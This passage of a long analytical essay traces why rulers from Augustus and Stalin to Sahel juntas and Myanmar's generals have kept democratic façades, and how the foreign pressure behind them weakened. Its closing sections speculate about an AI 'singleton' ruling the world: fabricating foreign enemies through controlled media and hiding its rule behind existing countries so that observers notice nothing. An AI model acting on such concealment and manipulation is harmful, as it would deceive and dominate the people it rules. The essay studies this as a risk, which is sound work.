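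The Tokugawa shoguns had kept the emperors in place for over 250 years, and this hurt them once foreigners did start making demands, because only the emperor's name could make a rebellion lawful. In 1858 the shogunate asked the emperor to approve a trade treaty with the United States, and he refused. It signed anyway, so its opponents could now say that it had defied him. In January 1868 warriors from several domains, led by Satsuma and Chōshū, took control of the court and declared the emperor's rule restored, and the Tokugawa lost the war that followed.

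### Elections with one candidate

The Soviet case is the hardest to interpret, because Soviet leaders did have foreign audiences. Their constitution of December 1936 gave every adult an equal and secret vote and restored rights to priests and to former kulaks, the better-off peasants whose property the state had taken. In March 1936 Stalin told the American newspaper publisher Roy Howard that he expected lively contests between candidates, though not between parties. He said the vote would be "a whip in the hands of the population" against badly run offices. At the first election, on 12 December 1937, every ballot had only one name. The official turnout was about 97 percent, and more than 98 percent of votes went to the approved candidates.

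Getty (1991), in *State and Society under Stalin*, notes that this vote took place at the height of the violence of 1937, but thinks that the leaders had wanted real contests. Getty's sources include an official voting schedule with rules for runoffs between candidates. Lomb (2018), in *Stalin's Constitution*, summarizes the argument: Moscow hoped that voters would remove incompetent local bosses, and it gave up on contested seats only in October 1937, because regional party leaders resisted. On this reading, the elections were first meant to control Soviet officials and became a façade when Moscow dropped the contests.

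Other historians see the constitution as more of a show. Robert Tucker argued that Stalin used it as a smokescreen for repression. Peter Solomon argued that it was designed to make the Soviet Union look respectable abroad and to strengthen the government's authority at home. Siegelbaum likewise says in *Stalin Constitution* that it was meant to look attractive to both Soviet citizens and foreigners.

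Stalin plausibly meant the 1936 constitution partly for foreigners. He feared Germany, and the Soviet Union joined the League of Nations in 1934 and made a pact with democratic France in 1935. He gave his fullest promise of contested elections to an American. According to *Russia*, Time's report on the congress that adopted the constitution, he spent 40 minutes of a two-hour speech answering foreign criticism of it. Some foreigners were impressed. In 1937 the British socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb called the country "the most inclusive and equalised democracy in the world."

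But the reform also has a domestic origin. *Mass Political Culture and the "National Discussion" of the Stalin Constitution* (Shmatov, 2020) reviews a book by the historian Olga Velikanova, who traces the reform to a memo of May 1933, before the Soviet Union joined the League or signed its pact with France. In the memo, Avel Enukidze, a senior official, proposed changing the election law, and he later defended the idea by pointing to changes in the countryside. Velikanova nevertheless places the reform in both its domestic and its international context.

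Lomb finds no archival evidence that Soviet leaders regarded the constitution as mere propaganda. This is some evidence of a domestic purpose, but Getty and Lomb relied heavily on the files of the bodies that organized the discussion and the elections, and those files might not record diplomatic motives. The scale of the campaign is better evidence. Before adopting the constitution, the government had people discuss a draft for six months, and its own figures record 623,334 meetings and more than 42 million participants. Foreign newspapers would have been just as impressed by the text without these meetings. Soviet citizens also kept voting for single candidates until the late 1980s, long after most Western governments had stopped taking such elections seriously. Foreign opinion probably influenced the constitution's wording and timing, but it doesn't explain why the state went to so much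 trouble at home.

The campaign caused the state problems beyond the expense of running it, because people took its promises seriously. Davies (2010), in *The Constitution and elections*, finds that people did not always interpret the propaganda about the constitution and elections as the regime intended. In the Kirov region, which Lomb studied, some farmers outside the collective farms refused to pay extra taxes on the grounds that the constitution had made everybody equal. A collective farmer told others to vote against Stalin because he "takes bread from us." When one district was left with a single candidate, people there said there was no point in voting.

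Asking people what they think can help a ruler govern them, and the discussion gave the state a mass display of obedience and a great deal of information, some of it unreliable. Lomb found the same few stories of "class enemies" in report after report from Kirov, probably because Moscow had asked for such stories and local officials had few to send. The reports still worried Moscow, and Lomb thinks they contributed to the mass repression of 1937. Velikanova's *Mass political culture under Stalinism* similarly argues that the discussion convinced Stalin that society was not yet Soviet enough, and that this helps explain why the terror spread from former oppositionists to officials and then to ordinary people.

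### The people these rulers needed

These cases, Japan most clearly, show that a façade can last for a long time without a foreign audience that demands it. But rulers with no foreigners to please have often let the old institutions lapse instead. France's kings did not call their national assembly, the Estates General, between 1614 and 1789. Denmark's king became an absolute monarch in 1660 and had a law written that said so.

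Augustus could not command every legion himself, the Tokugawa shoguns could not govern the lords' domains without the lords, and Stalin needed officials to carry out his orders and peasants to deliver grain. Each ruler's façade helped him get cooperation he needed, so we can't infer from these cases what a ruler would do if he needed nobody's cooperation, as might be true of a singleton.

The closest comparison in the data is with rulers who live off oil or other natural resources and depend less on their people's taxes. Miller finds that they did not change their spending after a bad election result. They also tended to be less likely to adopt multiparty elections, though that estimate is weak in some versions of the model. This suggests that rulers have less use for elections when they need their people less. But oil also protects rulers from foreign pressure, which may be why these regimes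 hold fewer multiparty elections.

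## What happened to façades when foreign pressure weakened?

Augustus and Stalin kept their façades largely for people at home, so neither shows what a modern autocrat does when foreigners stop demanding elections. The nearest thing to an experiment is the decline in Western pressure. That pressure weakened slowly from the mid-2000s, as China and Russia grew richer and bolder, and in 2025 the United States gave up most of its own efforts within a few months.

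The decline in foreign pressure is an imperfect test of why rulers keep façades. Pressure fell on nearly every country at once, so there are no unaffected countries to compare with, and it fell partly because rising powers were giving autocrats money and weapons. Rulers may also keep holding elections for years in case the pressure returns. Still, if façades existed mainly for foreigners, many should have disappeared.

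### The 35 regimes in 2019

In *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way (2020) revisit the 35 regimes from their book. They argue that the West dominated world politics for roughly fifteen years after the Soviet collapse and then lost much of its influence. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the 2008 financial crisis cost Western governments power, prestige and confidence. China and Russia, which had been black knights only in their own regions in the 1990s, began to shield governments worldwide.

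Western ties also lost some of their force. In the 1990s, local elites broke with presidents who put those ties at risk, as in Guatemala in 1993 and the Dominican Republic in 1994. When Honduras re-elected President Juan Orlando Hernández in a dubious vote, the Trump administration kept quiet. The Honduran elite had no reason to think the country's standing in Washington was at risk, and it kept supporting him.

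By 2019, however, only five of the 35 regimes had become hegemonic or closed autocracies: Belarus, Cambodia, Cameroon, Nicaragua and Russia. Fifteen were democracies and fifteen were still competitive authoritarian. The book had also counted fifteen democracies, but five of them were no longer democratic (Benin, Mali, Nicaragua, North Macedonia and Serbia), while Albania, Armenia, Georgia, Malaysia and Moldova had become democratic.

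Four of the five regimes that closed had foreign backers. Russia backed Belarus, France had long backed Cameroon, China backed Cambodia, and Venezuela gave Nicaragua subsidized oil and an estimated $4.5 billion in aid. The fifth, Russia, was too big to need a protector. If foreign pressure keeps façades in place, regimes shielded from it should be the ones that close. But five cases are not many, and Gabon was still competitive in 2019 despite French protection.

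All five countries kept holding elections. Belarus, Cambodia, Cameroon and Russia have all held national votes since 2019. Nicaragua held one in 2021, after police had arrested seven people who hoped to run against Daniel Ortega. These rulers removed the risk of losing but kept the voting, so weaker pressure produced five more façades in the strict sense.

### Rulers too weak to close

Levitsky and Way's most interesting explanation for the other cases is "pluralism by default." Many autocrats would end the competition if they could. But a state that can't deliver public services angers its citizens, so new opponents keep appearing. Its badly paid and badly led police and soldiers may fail to break up even a modest protest. And a ruling party that exists mostly on paper can't stop the ruler's allies from deserting him.

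In Kyrgyzstan in 2010, a few thousand lightly armed protesters overwhelmed the police, took over government buildings and brought down President Kurmanbek Bakiyev. Madagascar's Didier Ratsiraka fell in 2002 because the army stood aside after a stolen election, and his successor fell in 2009 after army units mutinied. After a Russian naval attack in late 2018, Ukrainian President Petro Poroshenko declared martial law, which would have postponed the coming election. Some of his allies objected, so he had to amend the declaration, and he then lost the election badly. Of the 32 competitive authoritarian regimes that Levitsky and Way counted in 2019, 21 were in Africa, where states are weakest.

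If this is right, the survival of competition in Malawi or Madagascar is strong evidence that the rulers were weak, but little evidence of what they wanted. These elections are also the opposite of a façade, because the incumbent could lose them and would prefer a vote he couldn't lose.

Levitsky and Way also think that autocrats lack an attractive rival model to democracy. In the 1930s fascism and communism had mass support around the world, and in the 1960s and 1970s respected leaders such as Tanzania's Julius Nyerere embraced single-party rule. A president who banned the opposition in those decades could say he was building something better. No admired theory supports that claim today, and neither China nor Russia has tried very hard to supply one. Russia has even backed opposition parties against autocrats in Kyrgyzstan and Moldova when those parties were friendlier to Moscow.

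People in most countries like being able to vote out a bad government, even if they have no deep attachment to liberal democracy. Levitsky and Way point to crowds demanding or defending competitive elections in Algeria, Sudan, Bolivia and Hong Kong. This explanation is harder to test than state weakness, but if it is true, a ruler who cancels an election offends his own citizens most.

The West also remained strong in 2019, as Levitsky and Way note. The United States spent three times as much as China on its military, and nine of the ten largest economies were established democracies. So their count came too early to show fully what happens to façades when foreign pressure weakens.

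The shift has continued since, and Nord and colleagues count 13 more closed autocracies at the end of 2025 than in 2019. Some countries joined the list without a ruler dropping a façade. Bangladesh joined in 2025 because an uprising had driven out its autocratic prime minister and the interim government had not yet held an election. Haiti is on the list because its elected officials' terms ran out and the state was too broken to replace them. But Burkina Faso is on it because army officers took power and decided not to hold a vote.

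### Four fronts that came down

Some rulers set up an institution while foreigners were watching and dropped it afterwards. These cases look like the strongest evidence that façades are meant for foreign audiences, but each also has a domestic explanation.

The Ottoman Empire proclaimed its first constitution on 23 December 1876, the day the great powers opened a conference in Constantinople to demand reforms in its Balkan provinces. Cannon fire announced it during the opening session. The Ottoman foreign minister told the delegates that the constitution gave all the sultan's subjects equal rights, so special reforms were unnecessary. The delegates were unimpressed and went home in January without an agreement. Russia declared war in April 1877. In February 1878, with the war lost and a Russian army close to the capital, Sultan Abdülhamid II suspended parliament, which did not meet again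 for thirty years.

The day was obviously chosen for the foreigners, but the constitution itself was not meant for them, or not mainly. Ottoman reformers had been calling for one since the 1860s, and in 1876 they deposed two sultans and put Abdülhamid on the throne after he promised to grant it. A commission was already working on the text before Britain proposed the conference. Foreign armies and navies had never been closer than when Abdülhamid closed parliament, so he did not close it because the pressure had gone. The deputies had been attacking his ministers over the war, and one told him to his face that he had asked for their advice too late. He had never wanted a parliament, and by then it had also failed to win him anything abroad. His government did keep up the easiest part of the façade, by continuing to print the constitution in its official yearbook.

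Foreign pressure explains more in Cambodia. The Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party, the Cambodia National Rescue Party, in November 2017 and banned 118 of its politicians from politics for five years. The next year the ruling party won all 125 seats in the National Assembly. Levitsky and Way attribute the ban to Chinese support and declining Western pressure, which together let Prime Minister Hun Sen undo what donors had forced on him in the 1990s.

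Hun Sen may instead have imposed the ban because he was afraid of losing. The opposition had won 55 of 123 seats in 2013 and about 44 percent of the vote in local elections five months before the ban. But he had faced a similar threat in 1997, when he overthrew his co-prime minister, Prince Norodom Ranariddh, whose party had beaten his in 1993. The United States and others cut aid, the United Nations left Cambodia's seat empty, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) postponed the country's admission. At the time, Hun Sen depended on foreigners who insisted that Ranariddh be allowed to compete, and he let him come home and run in an election the following year.

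The comparison isn't perfect, because by 2017 Hun Sen also had a much firmer hold on the army and the courts. Western governments also still applied some pressure. The EU withdrew part of Cambodia's tariff-free access to its market in 2020, and Hun Sen accepted the loss. He also kept holding elections with other, harmless parties on the ballot, and Nord and colleagues still class Cambodia as an electoral autocracy.

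Qatar's case is weaker. Its constitution, which voters approved in 2003, promised that citizens would elect two-thirds of the Shura Council, an advisory and legislative body. The government kept postponing the vote until October 2021, thirteen months before the country hosted the football World Cup. In November 2024, two years after the tournament, about 91 percent of voters approved abolishing council elections and letting the emir appoint all the members again.

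The timing of Qatar's council election suggests a show for World Cup visitors, and hopes of a better image may have helped to decide when the vote was finally held. But foreign critics of the tournament were mostly concerned with migrant workers, and no important government was making demands about the council. Qatar is very rich and hosts a large American air base, so it had little to fear from Western opinion. The election also caused trouble at home. The electoral law shut out many citizens whose families had settled in Qatar after 1930, and members of a large tribe, the Al Murrah, protested. The emir said in 2024 that the contest had set families and tribes against each other, which explains the end of the elections at least as well as the end of the World Cup does.

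### The Sahel

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger are the clearest recent cases of rulers giving up elections altogether. Levitsky and Way listed all three as competitive authoritarian in 2019. Soldiers seized power in Mali in August 2020, in Burkina Faso in 2022 and in Niger in July 2023, and none of the three has elected a government since.

The Malian officers promised to hand over power within eighteen months. In January 2022, after they proposed to stay for several more years, members of the West African regional bloc, ECOWAS, closed their borders with Mali and froze its assets. Under this pressure, the officers promised an election for early 2024. ECOWAS lifted the sanctions in July 2022, and the officers did not hold the election. In January 2024, the governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced that they were leaving ECOWAS, and they formed their own confederation that July.

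After that, the governments dropped their façades one by one. Burkina Faso's Captain Ibrahim Traoré gave himself five more years in May 2024. Niger's General Abdourahamane Tiani took a renewable five-year term in March 2025 and dissolved the political parties. Mali dissolved its parties in May 2025 and in July gave General Assimi Goïta a renewable five-year term without a vote. Burkina Faso abolished its parties in early 2026.

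The juntas blame the lack of elections on the war against jihadist groups, which hold large parts of all three countries. The war does make voting difficult, but Mali held presidential elections during it in 2013 and 2018, and its junta held a constitutional referendum in June 2023. The officers have since tolerated no rival who might beat them, which suggests they simply wanted to stay in power.

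But generals have usually wanted to stay. Outsiders made a difference in Niger, where the officers who took power in 1999 and 2010, when the government depended on Western money, held elections and left. Those who took power in 2023 could call on Russian soldiers, and they have stayed. Gabon, Chad and Guinea also had coups between 2020 and 2023, and all three have since held elections, which the coup leaders won. None of them had broken with its Western partners when it voted, while the three Sahelian governments had thrown out French troops and turned to Moscow. Insecurity explains part of the difference, since Gabon and Guinea have no jihadist war, but Chad has fought one for years.

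The Sahel is also a problem for pluralism by default. Levitsky and Way named Mali and Niger among the countries where weak armies and bureaucracies had kept autocrats from consolidating power. The same weakness made it easy for soldiers to overthrow the elected governments, but it didn't stop them from ending elections. The soldiers may not be able to keep power. In August 2026 mutinous troops fought for several hours in Niger's capital, and Russia said its forces had helped defeat them, according to allAfrica's *Niger Junta Remains in Control After Attempted Coup* (2026). An analyst interviewed in allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026) thought the junta had come out weaker and more dependent on Russia. A foreign protector can apparently give a weak ruler some of the strength needed to rule without elections.

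Mali still has no date for a vote. The African Union called for a return to constitutional order in July 2026, according to Journal du Mali's *Constitution : 3 ans après, le retour aux urnes en question* (2026). Journal du Mali's *Six ans après, ce que la transition a changé* (2026) reports that the transition, meant to last eighteen months, had reached its sixth anniversary. In November, ministers of the three countries were planning their confederation's next summit.

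Yet Mali has a constitution, which voters approved in that referendum, and an unelected transitional parliament. On 22 October 2026, all 119 members present approved a decree that lets the state strip people of Malian nationality even if they were born with it, according to The Rio Times' *Mali Votes 119 to Widen Nationality Loss* (2026). Hardly any Western government still asks Mali's rulers for a parliament like this one, so the rulers presumably find it useful at home, if only to make decrees look like laws and to give allies a salary.

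### The American retreat

The United States began its own withdrawal in January 2025, when a presidential order paused all development aid. In July, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government's aid agency, USAID, had stopped delivering assistance. Carothers (2026), in *America Walks Away from Global Democracy*, estimates that the administration eliminated close to 90 percent of American democracy aid in less than six months. The money had paid for things like local election monitors, independent media, anti-corruption groups and training for election officials. The National Endowment for Democracy survived because Congress kept funding it, but it accounts for only about a tenth of what the United States used to spend on democracy aid.

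On 17 July 2025 Rubio sent a cable telling every American embassy to stop commenting on foreign elections unless there was a "clear and compelling" American interest. When diplomats did comment, their messages should be "brief, focused on congratulating the winning candidate," and should avoid judging whether the vote was fair or legitimate, according to Reuters' *Trump administration tells US diplomats abroad not to opine on foreign elections* (2025). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Diplomacy Without Consequences* suggests that this may turn out to be the administration's most important step in Africa, even more than closing USAID.

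That could well be right, because the cable affects governments that never received much aid. If Washington congratulates every winner, a good report from observers makes no difference to a ruler's relations with Washington, and rulers lose one of the largest rewards for looking democratic.

American pressure has not vanished, but it now often depends on who wins. Before Argentina's legislative elections in October 2025, President Donald Trump said that a promised $20 billion currency swap was conditional on a good result for President Javier Milei's party. Before Honduras voted that November, he said that aid might stop if the conservative candidate lost. Carothers counts these among many open interventions for candidates the administration likes. An autocrat on good terms with Washington now gets the reward for winning, whether or not he wins fairly.

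The administration also declined to invite the OSCE to observe the American midterm elections of November 2026. ODIHR (2026), the OSCE's election-monitoring office, said these were the first federal elections without an invitation since it began observing in the United States in 2002. It had observed twelve, and it noted that OSCE members promised in 1990 to invite each other's observers. A White House spokeswoman replied that American elections would be "observed by American citizens" (Heilprin, 2026, *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms*). The administration has also pressed the OSCE to cut its budget, according to AFP's *Europe security body says monitors not invited to U.S. elections* (2026).

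The president's party lost both houses of Congress in these elections, so the government could lose the vote even though it had refused observers, which usually looks suspicious. The United States receives no aid or loans that depend on a clean report from observers, so it lost no foreign reward by refusing them. The refusal probably matters more for other governments, which can now turn observers away and cite the American example.

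### Has it changed elections yet?

There is no good measurement of the effect so far. V-Dem, which publishes annual democracy reports, found that the level of democracy was fairly stable in the vast majority of countries in 2025, the first year of the American retreat. The biggest drop was in the United States. But V-Dem scores things like fraud only in election years. A country that last voted in 2023 keeps its 2023 fraud score, so even a large effect on elections would show up slowly.

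The closure of USAID has had a measurable effect on violence. *Aiding peace or conflict* (Rohner, Sunde and colleagues, 2026) compares African regions that had received a lot of American aid per person with regions that had received less. Conflict followed similar trends in both groups during the 11 months before the cuts (University of Chicago, *Sudden USAID cuts fueled rising conflict across Africa, new study finds*), then rose more in the regions that lost more aid. Protests and riots increased fastest. Nobody seems to have produced a comparable estimate for elections, which are much harder to study this way because a country elects a president only once every four to seven years, while violence happens every week in many places.

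The cuts have hurt the people who watch and report on elections. Nearly half of the democracy organizations surveyed for the Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) had relied on American money for at least half of their budgets. According to Kraus, in *US aid cuts are damaging democracy*, nearly 60 percent had not replaced it. Some governments used the opportunity to go after these groups. In May 2025, El Salvador passed a law that puts a 30 percent tax on foreign donations. Two months later its legislature removed the limit on how often President Nayib Bukele could be re-elected, and Washington did not object. El Salvador still holds elections, but these changes made them easier for Bukele to win.

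Uganda is a rough test, because it voted in January 2026, after US aid cuts had closed programs that taught voters about the election. Devex's *US aid cuts shrink Uganda’s civic space ahead of 2026 elections* reports that the cuts "hollowed out" networks that had once reached rural and first-time voters. President Yoweri Museveni officially won about 72 percent of the vote, up from 58 percent in 2021. The cuts don't clearly explain the difference, because the 2026 election was bad in much the same way as the one in 2021, when USAID was still open. In 2021 his government also shut down the internet and arrested opposition supporters, and it refused so many observer credentials that the American embassy called off its observers.

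In October 2025, Tanzania's President Samia Suluhu Hassan officially won 98 percent of the vote after her two main rivals had been kept off the ballot, one of them in prison on a treason charge. Security forces killed large numbers of protesters. A regime might act this way if it had stopped worrying about foreigners. But African observers criticized the election openly, and in December the State Department said it was reviewing its relations with Tanzania, partly because of the violence, so there were limits to what a government could do even under the new policy.

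In Hungary, by contrast, Viktor Orbán lost an election in April 2026, although the United States, Russia and China all wanted him to win. Levitsky and Way had judged in 2020 that his hold on power looked secure. Carothers takes his defeat as proof that democracy is mostly a domestic matter. The EU's role complicates this a little, because it had been withholding billions of euros from Hungary over the rule of law, which gave voters a reason to want a different government. Hungary's elections were unfair but had never been a façade, and Orbán left office, though he could easily have found support abroad had he ignored the result.

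### An election for the neighbors

A ruler who no longer cares about the West may still have other foreigners to please, as Myanmar shows. The army seized power there in February 2021, jailed the elected leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, and dissolved her party two years later. It held an election in three rounds between 28 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, during a civil war. There was no voting in 65 of the 330 townships, and a new law made it a crime to criticize or disrupt the election. The army's party won about four-fifths of the contested seats, and the army appoints a further quarter of parliament. The new parliament then made Min Aung Hlaing, the general who had led the coup, president.

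Western governments had mostly dismissed Myanmar's election long before it took place, but China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, visited in August 2024 and offered help with the election and the census that had to come first. China has pipelines and trade routes through Myanmar and wanted a stable government there. It also had a great deal of leverage because it could influence the rebel armies along its border. In 2025, one of them returned a captured city to Myanmar's army after Chinese mediation. China, Russia, India, Belarus, Vietnam and Cambodia all sent election observers.

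A government that allows no competitive elections at home still had a reason to want one next door. A president with a parliament is easier to do business with than a general ruling by emergency decree, especially for neighbors who have to explain the relationship to others. It presumably didn't care whether the vote was fair. ASEAN had barred Min Aung Hlaing from its summits since 2021, and an election might, among other things, win him readmission. At first it didn't. ASEAN sent no observers and said in January 2026 that it had not endorsed the vote.

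The generals had domestic reasons too. The army wrote the 2008 constitution, which guarantees it seats in parliament and control of the security ministries, and an emergency government could not extend its own mandate forever. An election also gave restless officers and businessmen offices to compete for. But these reasons had existed since 2021, and the generals had repeatedly postponed the vote. They set a date after China had begun backing an election and the army had begun to recover territory. Either development could have prompted the decision, and their effects are hard to separate because China helped the army recover.

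So China and other neighbors can be the foreign audience, and they ask for less than Western donors did. A government that wants only a respectable partner may accept an election that would never satisfy the OSCE. In November 2025, a month before voting began, even the US Department of Homeland Security cited Myanmar's plans for "free and fair elections" among its reasons for ending protection from deportation for Myanmar's citizens in the United States.

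### What outlasted the pressure

Some cases support the idea that rulers keep democratic façades for foreign audiences. Hun Sen allowed his rivals to run when donors could hurt him and banned them when China could help him, and Niger's officers stopped holding elections once they had Russian protection. Foreign pressure had mattered in these places, but it had mostly preserved competition. When it weakened, strong rulers such as Hun Sen and Lukashenka got rid of their opponents but kept holding elections, which they evidently still found useful. Weak rulers in much of Africa went on facing real opponents because they could not get rid of them.

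Only a few governments, mostly military ones, have stopped holding national elections, and they stopped recently enough that they could still resume them, as soldiers in Niger did twice before. Many of the governments that lost American money in 2025 have not held an election since.

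## Which foreign motives would a singleton lose?

Every ruler who has kept a façade has had some foreigners to deal with. Mali's officers have Russia, Myanmar's generals have China, and even the Tokugawa shoguns had Dutch merchants at Nagasaki. A singleton would have no foreigners to deal with. Nobody has ever observed a singleton, so any claim about what it would do is an inference from human governments.

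Every foreign benefit Hyde lists, from aid to prestige, has to come from someone beyond the ruler's control who can give or withhold it.

| Motive | What it needs | Why a singleton lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid and credit | A donor or lender who owns something the ruler wants and can refuse to hand it over | Everything within reach is already in its domain |
| Fear of punishment | A government that can cut off trade, freeze assets or invade | A ruler that others could threaten would not be a singleton |
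| A signal of honesty | Outsiders who don't know what the ruler is like and will reward a good one | There are no outsiders to reward it |
| Observers' approval | Witnesses the ruler can't control, whose word other people trust | Every possible witness lives under its power |
| Elites' ties abroad | Officials and businesspeople with money, careers or friends in places the ruler doesn't control | There are no such places |

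Much of the last column follows from Bostrom's definition, which excludes a ruler with independent space colonies within reach. Suppose an AI ruled Earth while a few thousand people on Mars ran their own affairs. They could take in refugees, vouch for an election or refuse to sell something, so the AI would not be a singleton and some of the motives in the table might return. But they would return only to the extent that the colony had something the AI wanted or feared. Otherwise the colony would hardly affect the AI's plans, except by telling people on Earth what it knew.

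Aid is the foreign reward with the best evidence behind it, so losing it should matter most. The officers ruling Niger held elections in 1999 when they needed donors' money. An AI would probably care less about money than about chips, electricity and perhaps human labor, and a singleton would control the territory that held them all. It could still borrow from its own subjects, but it could also tax away whatever they had.

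No outsider would have leverage over a singleton, so it would not need a black knight, a foreign patron that shields a regime from outside pressure. But Eyadéma's long defiance of Togo's donors suggests that fear of punishment matters less than it seems to.

Hyde's game is the most exact model of the signal, and in it nobody invites election observers once the foreign reward is gone. People living under a singleton might well be unsure what kind of ruler they had, but they would not be a foreign audience, and they could reward it only if it needed something from them.

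Hyde suspects that many other practices began as similar signals, including independent central banks, investment treaties, private credit ratings and the admission of weapons inspectors. A singleton would have no foreign investors to reassure and nobody to inspect its weapons, so it would lose a reason for these practices as well as for elections.

Observers are a less clear case, because a singleton need not control what everyone thinks. Bostrom says it could contain "an enormous variety of independent agents" pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Some could be honest critics who monitored elections and published their findings. But the singleton could silence any of them, so a favorable report would be less credible than one from a foreigner who could go home and speak freely.

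Foreign ties influenced rulers through other people, such as the technocrats and business allies who restrained Fujimori in Peru. Under a singleton, officials and business owners might still object to its decisions, but they could not argue that those decisions would hurt their interests abroad.

If all five motives disappeared, a singleton that behaved like Hun Sen would lose its reasons for fair competition and credible witnesses but might still hold elections. This is a weak prediction, because Hun Sen had domestic reasons for holding elections that an AI might not share.

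### Nobody outside to object

Bostrom lists several things that limit the damage when one state goes bad. Other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene in it, and some of its people may emigrate. New technology may reach it from elsewhere, and better societies may inspire its people to reform or revolt. None of this would help people under a bad singleton.

Outsiders have also exposed façades, as foreign observers did in Togo. If a singleton faked an election, anyone who noticed would have to report it while living under the singleton's rule, and there would be no foreign newspaper to publish the report.

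The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that free neighbors have done more than anything else to soften totalitarian governments, the kind that try to control nearly every part of life. He makes the argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008):

1. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and both men ruled until they died.
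2. It softened when leaders such as Khrushchev, Deng Xiaoping and Gorbachev took over and would not keep paying the price in lives and wealth.
3. The main reason was probably that people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to have seen this for themselves, and they lost faith in their own system.
4. A government can protect its future leaders from such influences by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it then learns nothing from others and falls behind, until its neighbors can remove it at little risk.
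5. A totalitarian world government could cut out foreign influence without falling behind anybody, because there would be nobody to fall behind.

The argument works well for the Soviet Union, whose leaders gave up a system they could have kept enforcing. But, as Caplan admits, it rests on very few cases. The collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly one observation, since each government's fall helped bring down the next.

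Caplan also estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate rises to 25 percent if the number of independent countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1 percent if it does not fall at all. The gap between the last two figures is a poor measure of how much rivals matter, because much of it is true by definition: a totalitarian government can hardly rule the world while there are as many independent countries as today. The 25 percent is more informative, because it means he thinks lasting totalitarianism is less likely than not even with every rival gone.

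An AI would gain less than a human dictator from the disappearance of freer countries, because it would have less to fear from them. Rivals threatened the Soviet system mainly by changing the minds of the people who would inherit it, and an AI might never have an heir. On the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan summed up his view as "succession is the key to longevity." The careers organization 80,000 Hours describes how a dictator could leave an AI in charge of the army and the police after his death, with digital error correction keeping its goals constant. An AI ruling for itself could keep its own goals constant in the same way. If it ruled through human officials, though, they could still lose faith in it.

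The people it ruled would lose more, because they would have nowhere to flee to and no freer country to compare with their own. Ilya Somin, a legal scholar who favors open borders, stresses the loss of emigration in an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute. He argues that emigrating changes the government a person lives under, while a single vote almost never decides an election. He adds that a world government that did not call itself one might be more dangerous than one that did, because fewer people would notice it in time to organize against it. Somin is worried about international bodies that grow too strong, but his point applies at least as well to Bostrom's machine that nobody notices in daily life.

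People under a singleton could still compare its rule with the past. The first generation would remember elections that removed governments, and later generations could read about them unless the singleton controlled what they read. Bostrom also suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies, partly so that one society's mistakes would not become everyone's. People could then compare these societies with one another, but not with a society outside the singleton's control.

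Caplan doubts that an AI singleton will ever exist. Bostrom suggests that a country with a breakthrough in AI might use it to subjugate the rest. In a note to his chapter, Caplan replies that modern communications make it highly implausible that the first country could keep the technology to itself for long enough. He expects a world government to form democratically if it forms at all, and thinks it might then decay.

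On that route, nobody would need to build a front, because the institutions of the old democracy would already be there, as Rome's were for Augustus. Somin supposes that a democratic world government has a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship in any given year, and says this adds up to 37 percent over a century. But 37 percent is about the chance that it would still be a democracy after a hundred years (0.99^100), so the chance of dictatorship is about 63 percent. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but the corrected figure strengthens his point.

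Without foreigners, a democratic façade is less useful to a ruler but also safer to keep. Human autocrats have had to weigh the aid and prestige an election might bring against the risk that someone from abroad would expose it as a fraud. A singleton would have neither those benefits nor that risk, so the absence of foreigners alone does not settle whether it would keep a façade.

### Borrowed approval

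Rulers also use foreigners to persuade their own citizens. *Red Star over China*, published in 1937 by the American journalist Edgar Snow, won Mao Zedong a good deal of sympathy in the West. Many Chinese people read it too, and the Communist Party used praise from foreigners like Snow to win support at home before and after it took power in 1949. The praise was useful because Snow was a foreigner who did not work for the Party.

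Such praise seems to have a real but limited effect. For *How Useful is a Useful Idiot?*, McNamee and Liang surveyed about 4,800 people in China and the United States to test whether foreign voices make an authoritarian government's propaganda more convincing. They describe foreigners as partially effective, and *Authoritarian Persuasion at Home and Abroad* (2026), on foreign influencers in propaganda, reaches the same conclusion. A singleton without this tool would therefore lose only a modest benefit.

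Governments can also use foreign criticism to build support at home. According to Gruffydd-Jones, Chinese state media choose to report some foreign criticism of the country's human rights record because it leads citizens to think about defending the nation instead of about the people whose rights were violated, which makes them more likely to be satisfied with the government. He finds support for this in state media coverage and in a survey experiment on foreign pressure over women's rights. Caplan takes a similar idea from George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which three totalitarian states are always at war and each helps to keep up the others' fervor. A singleton would have no foreigners to blame, though it could invent some.

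An AI that controlled the world's media could probably invent a hostile country or a message from another star. There is some evidence that invented foreign involvement can persuade people. In *The enemy behind the scenes*, Wang and Hsu argue that autocracies can shift opinion by telling citizens that their country's main enemy is involved in a crisis, even if this is false. They surveyed the same Chinese citizens twice, starting at the very beginning of the war in Ukraine, and found that propaganda had persuaded them. But the evidence is observational, and inventing a country would be a much bigger lie than making false claims about the United States, China's main adversary, which Chinese people already had opinions about.

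A singleton would find staged friends harder to use than staged enemies. People can fear an enemy they know little about, but praise counts only if it comes from someone they trust who was free to criticize. Even zombie monitors, who endorse flawed elections, depend on real observers who sometimes condemn elections. If everybody knew that one AI ruled the world, nobody could pass as an independent foreigner. Once people knew how easily the AI could fake a witness, they might discount the real ones too.

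The simplest solution would be to leave the existing countries in place and conceal who ruled them. Kenyan observers could then watch an election in Ghana and truthfully report that officials had counted the votes correctly and that both sides had received fair coverage on television. Nobody would have to coach or bribe the observers, because they look at voter registers, campaigns and ballots, none of which would show that the winner lacked the final say. This front would be larger than any a human ruler has kept, since it would include foreign relations as well as elections. Its only audience would be the people the AI ruled, so the AI would have a reason to keep it only if it needed something from them.

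### Who recognizes a world state?

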